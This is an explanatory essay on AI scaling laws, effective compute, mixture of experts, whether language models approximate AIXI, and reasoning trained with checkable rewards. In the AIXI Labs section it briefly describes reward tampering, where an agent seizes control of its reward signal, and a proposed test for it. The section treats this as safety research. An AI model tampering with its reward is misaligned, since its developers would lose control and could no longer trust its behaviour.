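Chinchilla's main conclusion, that developers should increase model size and data in roughly equal proportions, has held up well. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had implied that developers with ten times the computation should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the Chinchilla guidance and describes studies that trace the disagreement to details such as which weights to count and how to tune the training procedure. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper on recovering data from charts, also supports equal scaling, but its confidence interval is more than forty times as wide as the original. Even the wider interval matters little in practice,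 because over a hundredfold increase in computation it changes the recommended model size by about 11% in either direction.

The floor is much less certain. The correction raised it by 0.13, slightly more than the gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. The law is therefore more reliable for deciding how to divide a budget than for estimating how much improvement is still possible.

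The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule of 20 tokens per weight minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because each answer will then cost less.

### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a small fall could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or from a large improvement in one rare skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the deciding step in a calculation, and a model's probability of predicting it correctly rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average falls by only 0.00046, so a useful new ability would barely show on the loss curve.

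The same problem appears when Chinchilla is compared with its predecessor, Gopher. The two models used the same amount of computation, but Gopher had four times as many weights and about a quarter of the data. With the corrected constants, the formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss will be only about 0.02 lower. Yet Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the training optimiser and the way the model split text into tokens, so the new balance of size and data may not explain the whole gain. Either way, nobody could have worked out from the predicted loss that scores would rise in chemistry and fall in formal logic.

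Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly when the underlying improvement is gradual. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Genewein and colleagues note that some apparent jumps in ability may be artefacts of this kind of scoring. Even where this explains a jump, someone who has only the loss curve doesn't know how many steps the task has or how reliable the model is at each one.

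The Chinchilla law covers only pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, often reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. A model can improve greatly at programming during those stages without getting better at predicting ordinary text.

### Effective compute

Progress also comes from using computation more efficiently. Effective compute combines the amount of computation available with improvements in the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware.

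Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to 10 because each estimate is uncertain. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes two years. Without the algorithmic gains, it would take about three and a half.

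Small differences in these estimates compound quickly. Genewein and colleagues also cite a study that puts the algorithmic gain at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would make the total 32 times larger after five years. Treating algorithmic gains as if they were extra chips is also a problem. Researchers measure these gains by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and a method that triples efficiency on one test may help less on another.

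Scaling measured in effective compute is hard to separate from new ideas, because algorithms are the largest of the three factors on this estimate. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic gains to many small changes and relatively little to breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Anyone who forecasts by extending the trend in effective compute therefore assumes researchers will keep having ideas at the usual rate.

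Laboratories need computation for research on new algorithms as well as for their largest models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the cloud "our workbench" in an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, and said that researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale to find out whether it works.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is a change to the transformer that lets a model have more weights without a proportional increase in computation per token. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small network, called a router, that scores the experts for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process that token.

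Suppose a model has 64 experts with 1 billion weights each, plus 6 billion weights that every token uses. If the router picks two experts for each token, the model stores 70 billion weights but uses only 8 billion per token. It needs the memory of a 70-billion-weight model but roughly the computation of an 8-billion-weight one.

A model that uses only 8 billion of its 70 billion weights for each token doesn't fit neatly into the Chinchilla formula, which has a single parameter count, N. Counting all 70 billion weights overstates the computation per token, and counting only 8 billion leaves out most of what the model can store. Anyone extending the formula to these models has to measure a new relationship.

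In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence that the computational benefits of the mixture-of-experts design seemed to shrink in very large models, but developers have still adopted it widely. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach says more than 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 use it, and Genewein and colleagues say it makes models with a trillion or more weights manageable. Because developers use this architecture mainly to continue scaling, it does not clearly belong to either side of a debate that sets architecture against scale.

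### What laboratory leaders say is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known statement that the period of simple scaling is over. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

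Sutskever's two main reasons were that pretraining will run out of data and that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a second student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours. Sutskever suspected that companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to score well on.

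He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe that it would transform everything. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that progress will not stall, though "something important" will still be missing. He also doubted that "scaling" was a useful word once people were looking for more productive ways to use the same computation.

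Hassabis is more optimistic about existing methods. In Y Combinator's spring 2026 interview, *Agents, AGI & The Next Big Scientific Breakthrough*, he was "pretty sure" that large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and written reasoning would all be part of the final architecture for AGI. He listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved, and put the odds at "about 50-50" that existing techniques could solve them with incremental innovation, rather than one or two big ideas still being missing. In another interview, with Big Technology, he said that known techniques had "plenty of headroom" but that one or two big breakthroughs might be needed.

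At the Stanford event where he described OpenAI's early bet, Altman also made his most quoted remark on the subject. He said there was probably "another new architecture to find" that would be as large a gain as the transformer had been over LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that scaling will not lead to AGI, treats this as an admission that he was right in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*.

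That reading goes beyond Altman's words. He predicted that a better architecture exists but did not say that AGI depends on finding it. The Stanford Daily reports that he also told the audience that current second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. Marcus's stronger point is that Altman had claimed, about fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Marcus also counts Hassabis among those who are no longer "on board", but omits that Hassabis gives existing techniques even odds.

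These are informed judgements, and none of the three men published a calculation behind them. Their interests also differ, since Altman and Hassabis run organisations that spend heavily on computation, while Sutskever's smaller company has more to gain if research matters more than spending. How the large companies spend their money is some further evidence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. A company that was certain the transformer would suffice would have little reason to do this, except perhaps as a cheap precaution.

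### Would a new paradigm interrupt the trend?

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that AGI need not be far away even if it requires a new paradigm, though many people assume otherwise.

Alexander's first argument uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it survives at least another t years is T/(T + t). Transformers are about nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance that an equally important advance arrives within nine years and a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the corresponding periods are 16 years and about five.

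The calculation is useful against anyone who is certain that a new paradigm is decades away. It is a weak forecast, though, because it uses only the age of the last breakthrough and no information about the problem to be solved. The result also depends on which breakthroughs count. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes written reasoning, which he dates to 2024. If he had counted from that breakthrough, the expected wait would have been two years.

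Alexander's second argument is that laboratories will not risk much on new paradigms while more computation still improves language models. If that stops, he expects them to try the alternatives they already know about and find one that works, after which "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". The chips, power stations and money would already be there. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer was invented, and Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which would not have to be repeated.

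Mixture of experts fits this account well because developers could keep using the data and machines they already had. A more radical change might not fit, because it could require data that is hard to collect. Transformer reports that companies building world models, which predict how a situation will change, want first-person videos of everyday tasks, and that these are much harder to obtain than text. A laboratory could move its chips to such a paradigm within months but still need years to collect the data. Alexander's argument also assumes that at least one of the known alternatives will work.

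### How forecasts have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Forecasts based on past trends were mostly too pessimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, whereas they should have been too optimistic if scaling were running out.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
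| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluator METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

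Todd's forecasts were higher than most on both tests but still far too low. He gives two reasons. He often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also underestimated how quickly ordinary percentages rise when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

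The result in mathematics is especially relevant to Sutskever's complaint about training for tests. A company can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, but not on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. By October 2026, models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of other open problems, which shows more than preparation for known questions. However, computers can often check mathematical answers, which makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. Success there is weaker evidence about work in which success is hard to define.

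These results support continued investment in the whole approach, but they do not show that larger pretraining runs were responsible for the gains. Todd originally predicted rapid progress from four sources: pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation used while answering, and the software around the model. All four improved during the same period, so someone who thinks pretraining can bring little further improvement could accept every number in the table and attribute the gains to the other three.

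The forecasts also show how uncertain extrapolation is, since people who extended past trends made large errors even over 18 months. These errors happened to favour those who expect scaling to succeed, but future errors may not.

### The argument from learning efficiency

The main remaining argument against the sufficiency of scale is that models need far more experience than people do. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows far less than a model, but understands what they know more deeply. Transformer contrasts a teenager in Florida, who can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system is not a language model, but it shows that a system can learn a useful skill from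 large amounts of data without becoming a quick learner.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher interviewed by Transformer, questions whether people are better than AI models at learning in general. Evolution may have prepared the human brain for things that matter to humans, such as recognising faces, which would not help it predict how a protein folds. Recent models have also become much better at learning within a single task. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's hidden games would be hard to explain if the model could only repeat what it had seen. However, those scores don't account for the enormous amount of training it had before the games.

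How much inefficient learning matters depends on the definition of AGI. It would disqualify a system under ARC Prize's definition, but not under OpenAI's if the developer could afford enough data.

Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach is not enough for human-level AGI. They expect that at least some additions will be necessary, such as learning during use and training for robust decisions in interactive settings. They call these additions evolutions of the current paradigm, because large research groups are already working on them with the largest models, and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models lack something more fundamental than these additions.

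### What extrapolation cannot show

A scaling law describes what happens when developers increase the quantities in the formula and keep everything else much the same, so it cannot show whether a system needs a part that the formula leaves out. For example, a model that reached the floor E would predict text as well as anything could, but its weights would still stay fixed during use. The weights may not need to change, because notes and other external memory might serve the same purpose.

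The law is also less reliable when extrapolated far beyond the data it was fitted to. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion weights, so the 700-billion-weight example lies well outside their range. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of "significant uncertainty" when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, and they saw signs that the best model size did not follow a perfectly straight trend.

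The scaling formula also doesn't guarantee that enough data will be available. Hoffmann and colleagues project that training a model with 10 trillion weights optimally would require 216 trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Larger models cannot fully compensate for a shortage of data. Under the formula's corrected constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly worse than the 1.886 predicted for a model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and data. Developers can generate more data with models, simulations and interactive tasks, but the formula assumes that new data is of the same kind as the old.

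Money also limits scaling. If spending on computation kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, each $1 billion of annual spending today would grow to about $98 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten. Spending growth will have to slow well before then unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. If spending stopped growing while the other two trends continued, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.5 a year. Most of that growth would come from research into better algorithms.

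## Do language models approximate AIXI?

AIXI combines an ideal predictor with exhaustive planning. Language models are also predictors, and they improve with scale, so some researchers argue that these models are becoming a rough approximation of AIXI. Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, including Marcus Hutter, who proposed AIXI. Their argument has four steps, some much better supported than others.

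| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Minimising log loss is the same as compressing data | Proved |
| No computable compressor beats Solomonoff's by more than a fixed number of bits | Proved, relative to a chosen reference machine |
| A large network trained on varied data moves towards Solomonoff's predictor | Proved for perfectly trained networks and random programs; measured in small networks; an analogy for models trained on internet text |
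| Adding search and planning gives something like AIXI | Proved for some ideal agents; an analogy for language models |

### Prediction as compression

A lossless compressor turns a file into a shorter one from which a decoder can recover the original exactly. It gives shorter codes to more likely data, so it needs a good predictor. Ideally, a symbol that the predictor gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode.

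A message of 750 As and 250 Bs takes 811 bits to encode with a model that always gives A a probability of 3/4, at 0.415 bits for each A and 2 bits for each B. It takes 1,000 bits with a model that treats the letters as equally likely. An overconfident model that gives A a probability of 0.9 uses only 0.152 bits for each A but 3.32 for each B, or 944 bits in total. Each total is also the model's log loss summed over the message, so training that lowers a language model's loss shortens the code one could make with it. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 1.94 nats per token, or 2.8 bits.

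Arithmetic coding gets close to the ideal code length. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the letter that occurred. For the message AAB, the 3/4 model narrows the interval to 0–0.75, then 0–0.5625, and finally 0.4219–0.5625. The last interval is 0.14 wide, which is the probability of the whole message. The coder then sends enough binary digits to identify a range inside that interval, here 0111, which stands for 0.4375–0.5. That takes 4 bits, against an ideal of 2.83, and the overhead stays below 2 bits however long the message is. The decoder runs the same model and repeats the divisions to recover the letters.

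In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used language models as compressors in this way. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, feeding the models 2,048 bytes at a time. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
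|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, general-purpose | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2, general-purpose | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed images and speech better than specialised programs. A small transformer made both more than twice their original size.

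The comparison looks very different if the model counts as part of the compressed file. At 2 bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the total is about 14,000% of the original size. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio to find a better balance between model size and compression. Some were competitive with standard compressors even with their weights counted, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to emerge between 20 million and a billion weights, although differences in training data may explain part of the change.

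### Solomonoff's predictor as the best compressor

Solomonoff's mixture gives a predictor q with an ℓ-bit program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so it assigns any data at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that q assigns. Compressing data with the mixture therefore takes at most ℓ bits more than compressing it with q, however much data there is. If q's program is 5,000 bits long, the extra length is negligible on a gigabyte of data. For Chinchilla it could be as much as 140 gigabytes, so the guarantee would mean little on any smaller dataset.

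Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, deal with this problem by giving the ideal predictor's programs access to all existing information. If that includes the training text, Chinchilla can be described much more briefly, as the result of running its training procedure on that text. They prove that an algorithm can predict better than this version of the ideal predictor only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data.

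Ebtekar and colleagues begin their case for preferring short programs with a puzzle. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18, and it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it also leaves 0 unchanged, but a cubic formula that fits all three observations turns 0 into 9. Among all the functions that fit, equally many give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Experience with earlier puzzles helps only if we assume that later ones will resemble them. Every learner therefore has to start with some preference, and the paper argues for preferring programs that are short given what is already known.

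They acknowledge that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity in a suitable language, and they list several critics who reject Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard. The dispute is over whether the theorem about code length identifies the right ideal, not whether the theorem is true. The choice of reference machine causes the same difficulty here as it does for AIXI.

### Training on random programs

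A network with fixed weights can still adapt to the contents of its context window. Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, picked at random. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before the first toss, the best forecast for heads is 50%. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the sequence comes from the first coin, so the best forecast is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A network can minimise its loss over many such sequences only by producing these numbers, so its fixed weights must carry out Bayesian inference on the tosses it has seen. In 2019, Pedro Ortega and colleagues established the general result that the Bayesian mixture of all the training sources, each weighted by how often it occurs, achieves the lowest possible loss.

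If the sources are random programs instead of coins, that mixture is Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with limits that make it computable in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained five kinds of network on outputs of up to 256 symbols. Training lasted 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences each.

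Solomonoff's own predictions cannot be computed, so the study compared the networks with a looser standard, the length of a shortened version of the program behind each output. Every network did better than this standard, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. A separate experiment allowed a stricter test by using a simpler family of sources, for which context tree weighting, the method in MC-AIXI-CTW, gives the exact Bayesian answer. The largest transformer matched that answer on sequences of 256 symbols. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, although the exact method works at any length.

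Training on random programs also slightly improved transformers' accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality, but the experiments show that ordinary training can produce a near-perfect Bayesian predictor when the sources are simple enough to check.

### From random programs to internet text

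In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. They write that one can view pretraining on internet-scale data as "a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale".

Some of the support for this comes from another theorem by Grau-Moya and colleagues, which shows that the mixture remains universal even if the training programs are heavily skewed towards interesting ones, as long as every program has some chance of appearing. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, treats a large collection of human writing, code and mathematics as roughly such a skewed sample. This is an analogy, since nobody has shown that internet text meets the theorem's condition. The review notes that human data does not cover the outputs of all computable programs. It also cites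 Falck and colleagues, who found that large language models systematically violate a condition that Bayesian forecasts must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

A predictor whose average loss is close to ideal can still do badly in some environments. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening sequence a probability of one in a million, and an imperfect copy makes coin-flip guesses for the 10,000 binary symbols that follow it. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the copy's average loss per sequence, which a developer would hardly notice. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the copy would make 10,000 useless predictions. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, use this construction to prove that the extra error can grow exponentially with the length of the environment's shortest program. If environments appear as often as they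 did in training, the average extra error is only about as large as the gap in loss.

Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable environment, so low average loss is not enough to give a language model the same guarantee. Li and Teng suggest that developers add more training data for rare but important tasks, but a model could still perform poorly on tasks the developers don't choose.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) directly tests 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. Each model predicted strings of digits from a known class of 177,591 programs. The paper compares the models with a simple method that forecasts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A Bayesian mixture that initially gives this method a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10 (3.32)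 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the simple method, the median 36.5 and the worst 128.

The 10% weight is a choice, and a mixture with a smaller weight could fall further behind. Over 256 digits, three of the models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit weights between about 1/128 and 1/8,000. The others kept losing ground, which no fixed weight explains. The models also gave some probability to symbols that were not digits. This may be a less serious fault than it looks, because Genewein and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must give the ideal agent the same training data. A Solomonoff predictor that had read the same text would also expect a run of digits to end at some point.

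Zenil and colleagues do not apply their conclusion to the newest systems, such as Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra, which they consider hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods. Their result is good evidence against the claim that next-token training alone produces Solomonoff's predictor, but it does not show whether larger models or different data would come closer.

### Adding search and planning

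AIXI also has to choose actions. *From AGI to ASI* proposes adding "explicit planning and decision-making scaffolding" to the predictor, including search while the system is running. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far today's agent software provides this scaffolding, or how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to plan and make decisions internally.

Some theory suggests that an agent doesn't need a separate planning component. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions as well as its environment. It estimates the value of each available action, assuming it will then act as predicted, takes the best one, and updates its predictions of itself. They proved that its expected performance, judged by its own beliefs about the environment, approaches AIXI's over time. Like AIXI, Self-AIXI is an ideal that no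 computer can run.

Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on positions from 10 million chess games, using scores that the chess program Stockfish had given to each position or move. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that the models played strongly without searching ahead, even from positions absent from their training data. The models, which had up to 270 million weights, did not fully match Stockfish. The result shows that a network trained to make predictions can gain much of the benefit of planning, though here Stockfish had already done the planning to produce the scores.

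Imitation can also lead a predictor to treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a model learns from recordings of an expert who knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens that door. If the model doesn't know where the prize is, it may choose the left door and then take its own choice as evidence that the prize is there. AIXI does not make this mistake, because it treats its actions as choices and updates only on the environment's responses. Training that lets a model act and see the results can correct the error, which is one reason to expect more from reinforcement learning than from imitation alone.

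Genewein and colleagues add that today's models have clear limitations in "continual learning, very long-context tasks, and robust planning". AIXI's definition assumes unlimited resources in all three areas. They see no fundamental theoretical barrier to closing these gaps, but call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive at the moment".

Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, question whether an ideal with unlimited computation is a useful guide. A machine that can check answers and has unlimited time can solve a problem by trying every candidate, without learning anything. They argue that learning is valuable because it saves time. For example, if past data shortens the description of a good method from 50 bits to 30, a search through methods in order of length can run about a million (2²⁰) times faster.

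They also prove that data drawn from Solomonoff's prior would provide no such speed-up. This is consistent with the experiments with random programs, because the theorem concerns a solver that can already run any program, which an untrained network cannot do. The theorem suggests that a real system needs data from the world it will work in, and that its speed matters as well as its accuracy.

### AIXI Labs and the dispute over reward

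In July 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Cole Wyeth announced AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI to find risks and safeguards that also apply to real systems. Its founders regard language models as the best known approximation to AIXI. They also expect agents that learn continually and pursue long-term rewards to converge on some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. They accept that this claim needs a more rigorous basis, and they are unsure how close the convergence will be. Wyeth also believes, more modestly, that AIXI is the simplest model that captures the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if language models approximate AIXI poorly.

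One critic replied that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. AIXI maximises whatever reward it is given, while developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. This difference doesn't matter in a simple game where the agent is too weak to cheat. But if an agent could seize control of its reward signal, doing so might be optimal for AIXI and a serious failure for the developer. Current training avoids much of this problem because pretraining makes the model's behaviour fairly predictable, and later training uses short episodes and a reward the model cannot easily tamper with. The critic expects developers to move to longer-term rewards only if these still produce the behaviour they want.

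This objection weakens the step from a good predictor to AIXI, because a system could predict and plan very well without making reward its goal. It does not affect the comparison with Solomonoff's predictor, because pretraining uses no reward. Researchers could test the founders' expectation by training models on increasingly long tasks and checking whether the models pursue the reward itself when it conflicts with what their developers intended.

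## Reasoning: trained chains of thought and computation at test time

A language model does only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, whereas AIXI examines every possible future instantly. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the chain gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then add the two, which is easier than producing 408 at once.

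Researchers first used prompts to get models to write chains of thought. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have trained models to write chains that lead to correct answers. Some small experimental networks refine an answer internally over many passes instead of writing a chain.

### Training with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards responses that people prefer. In many reasoning tasks, a program can check the result instead, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the usual setup for mathematics, described in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place. A program then compares that answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

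OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without example chains of thought to imitate. During training, the model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others. The answer with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

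Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity, averaged over the answers and over the tokens in each answer:

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, training stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it has fallen by 20%. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving.

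Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24 and only one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats each answer as a single choice with a 25% probability and leaves out the penalty. The model computes these probabilities from four adjustable scores, which start equal. The gradient for each score is its advantage divided by 4, and a step of 0.3 along the gradient gives these results.

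| Final answer | Reward | Advantage | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 1.732 | +0.130 | 25% | 28.4% |
| 398 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.043 | 25% | 23.9% |
| 418 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.043 | 25% | 23.9% |
| 368 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.043 | 25% | 23.9% |

A real update changes weights that the model also uses for other questions, so training on many separate problems can teach the model a general habit, such as checking its arithmetic.

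If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 0.4% chance of producing a correct answer in a group of four, so the method needs problems that the model can already solve sometimes. It also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a chain contains a mistake but reaches the right answer by luck, training makes the mistake more likely too.

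### Spending more computation on an answer

Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a problem after training. The simplest way to increase it is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) stopped a model from ending its chain and added the word "Wait", which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%. But more writing does not always help. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which suppressing words like "Wait" shortened the output without lowering accuracy. In long tasks, it also matters whether the harness keeps the earlier reasoning.

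Another way to use more computation at test time is to make many attempts in parallel. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%. At least one succeeds the other 88% of the time, and a reliable checker can pick it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) measured this effect on real software bugs, using automatic tests as the checker. One model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250.

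Without a checker, the system can't identify which of the 20 answers, if any, is correct. Choosing one at random succeeds 10% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. Taking the most common answer helps only if the right answer is the most common. If the model gives the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong one 30% of the time, more attempts make this method more likely to choose the wrong answer. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

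Even a fairly good checker limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the system submits the first answer it accepts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, 20 attempts give a 66% chance of submitting a right answer, and no number of attempts can raise this above 69%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the maximum is 17%.

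The 88% figure also depends on every problem being equally hard. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a small model solved 10% of AIME problems per attempt. If its chance had been 10% on every problem, it would have solved about 81% of them within 16 attempts at each. It solved 30%, because its chance was much better than 10% on some problems and close to zero on many others.

Search uses computation more selectively by scoring partial solutions, extending the promising ones and abandoning the rest. It therefore needs a checker that can evaluate unfinished solutions. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that a small model given extra test-time compute could outperform a model 14 times as large on problems where the small model already had some success. On the hardest problems, more pretraining was the better use of computation.

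### New abilities or existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use existing ones more often. Much of the evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning draws on abilities a model already has. It compares models' performance in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original, or base, models caught up and often overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another comparison, with 1,024 attempts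 at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the base model solved every problem the trained model solved, plus four more.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model could easily guess a correct answer in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems.

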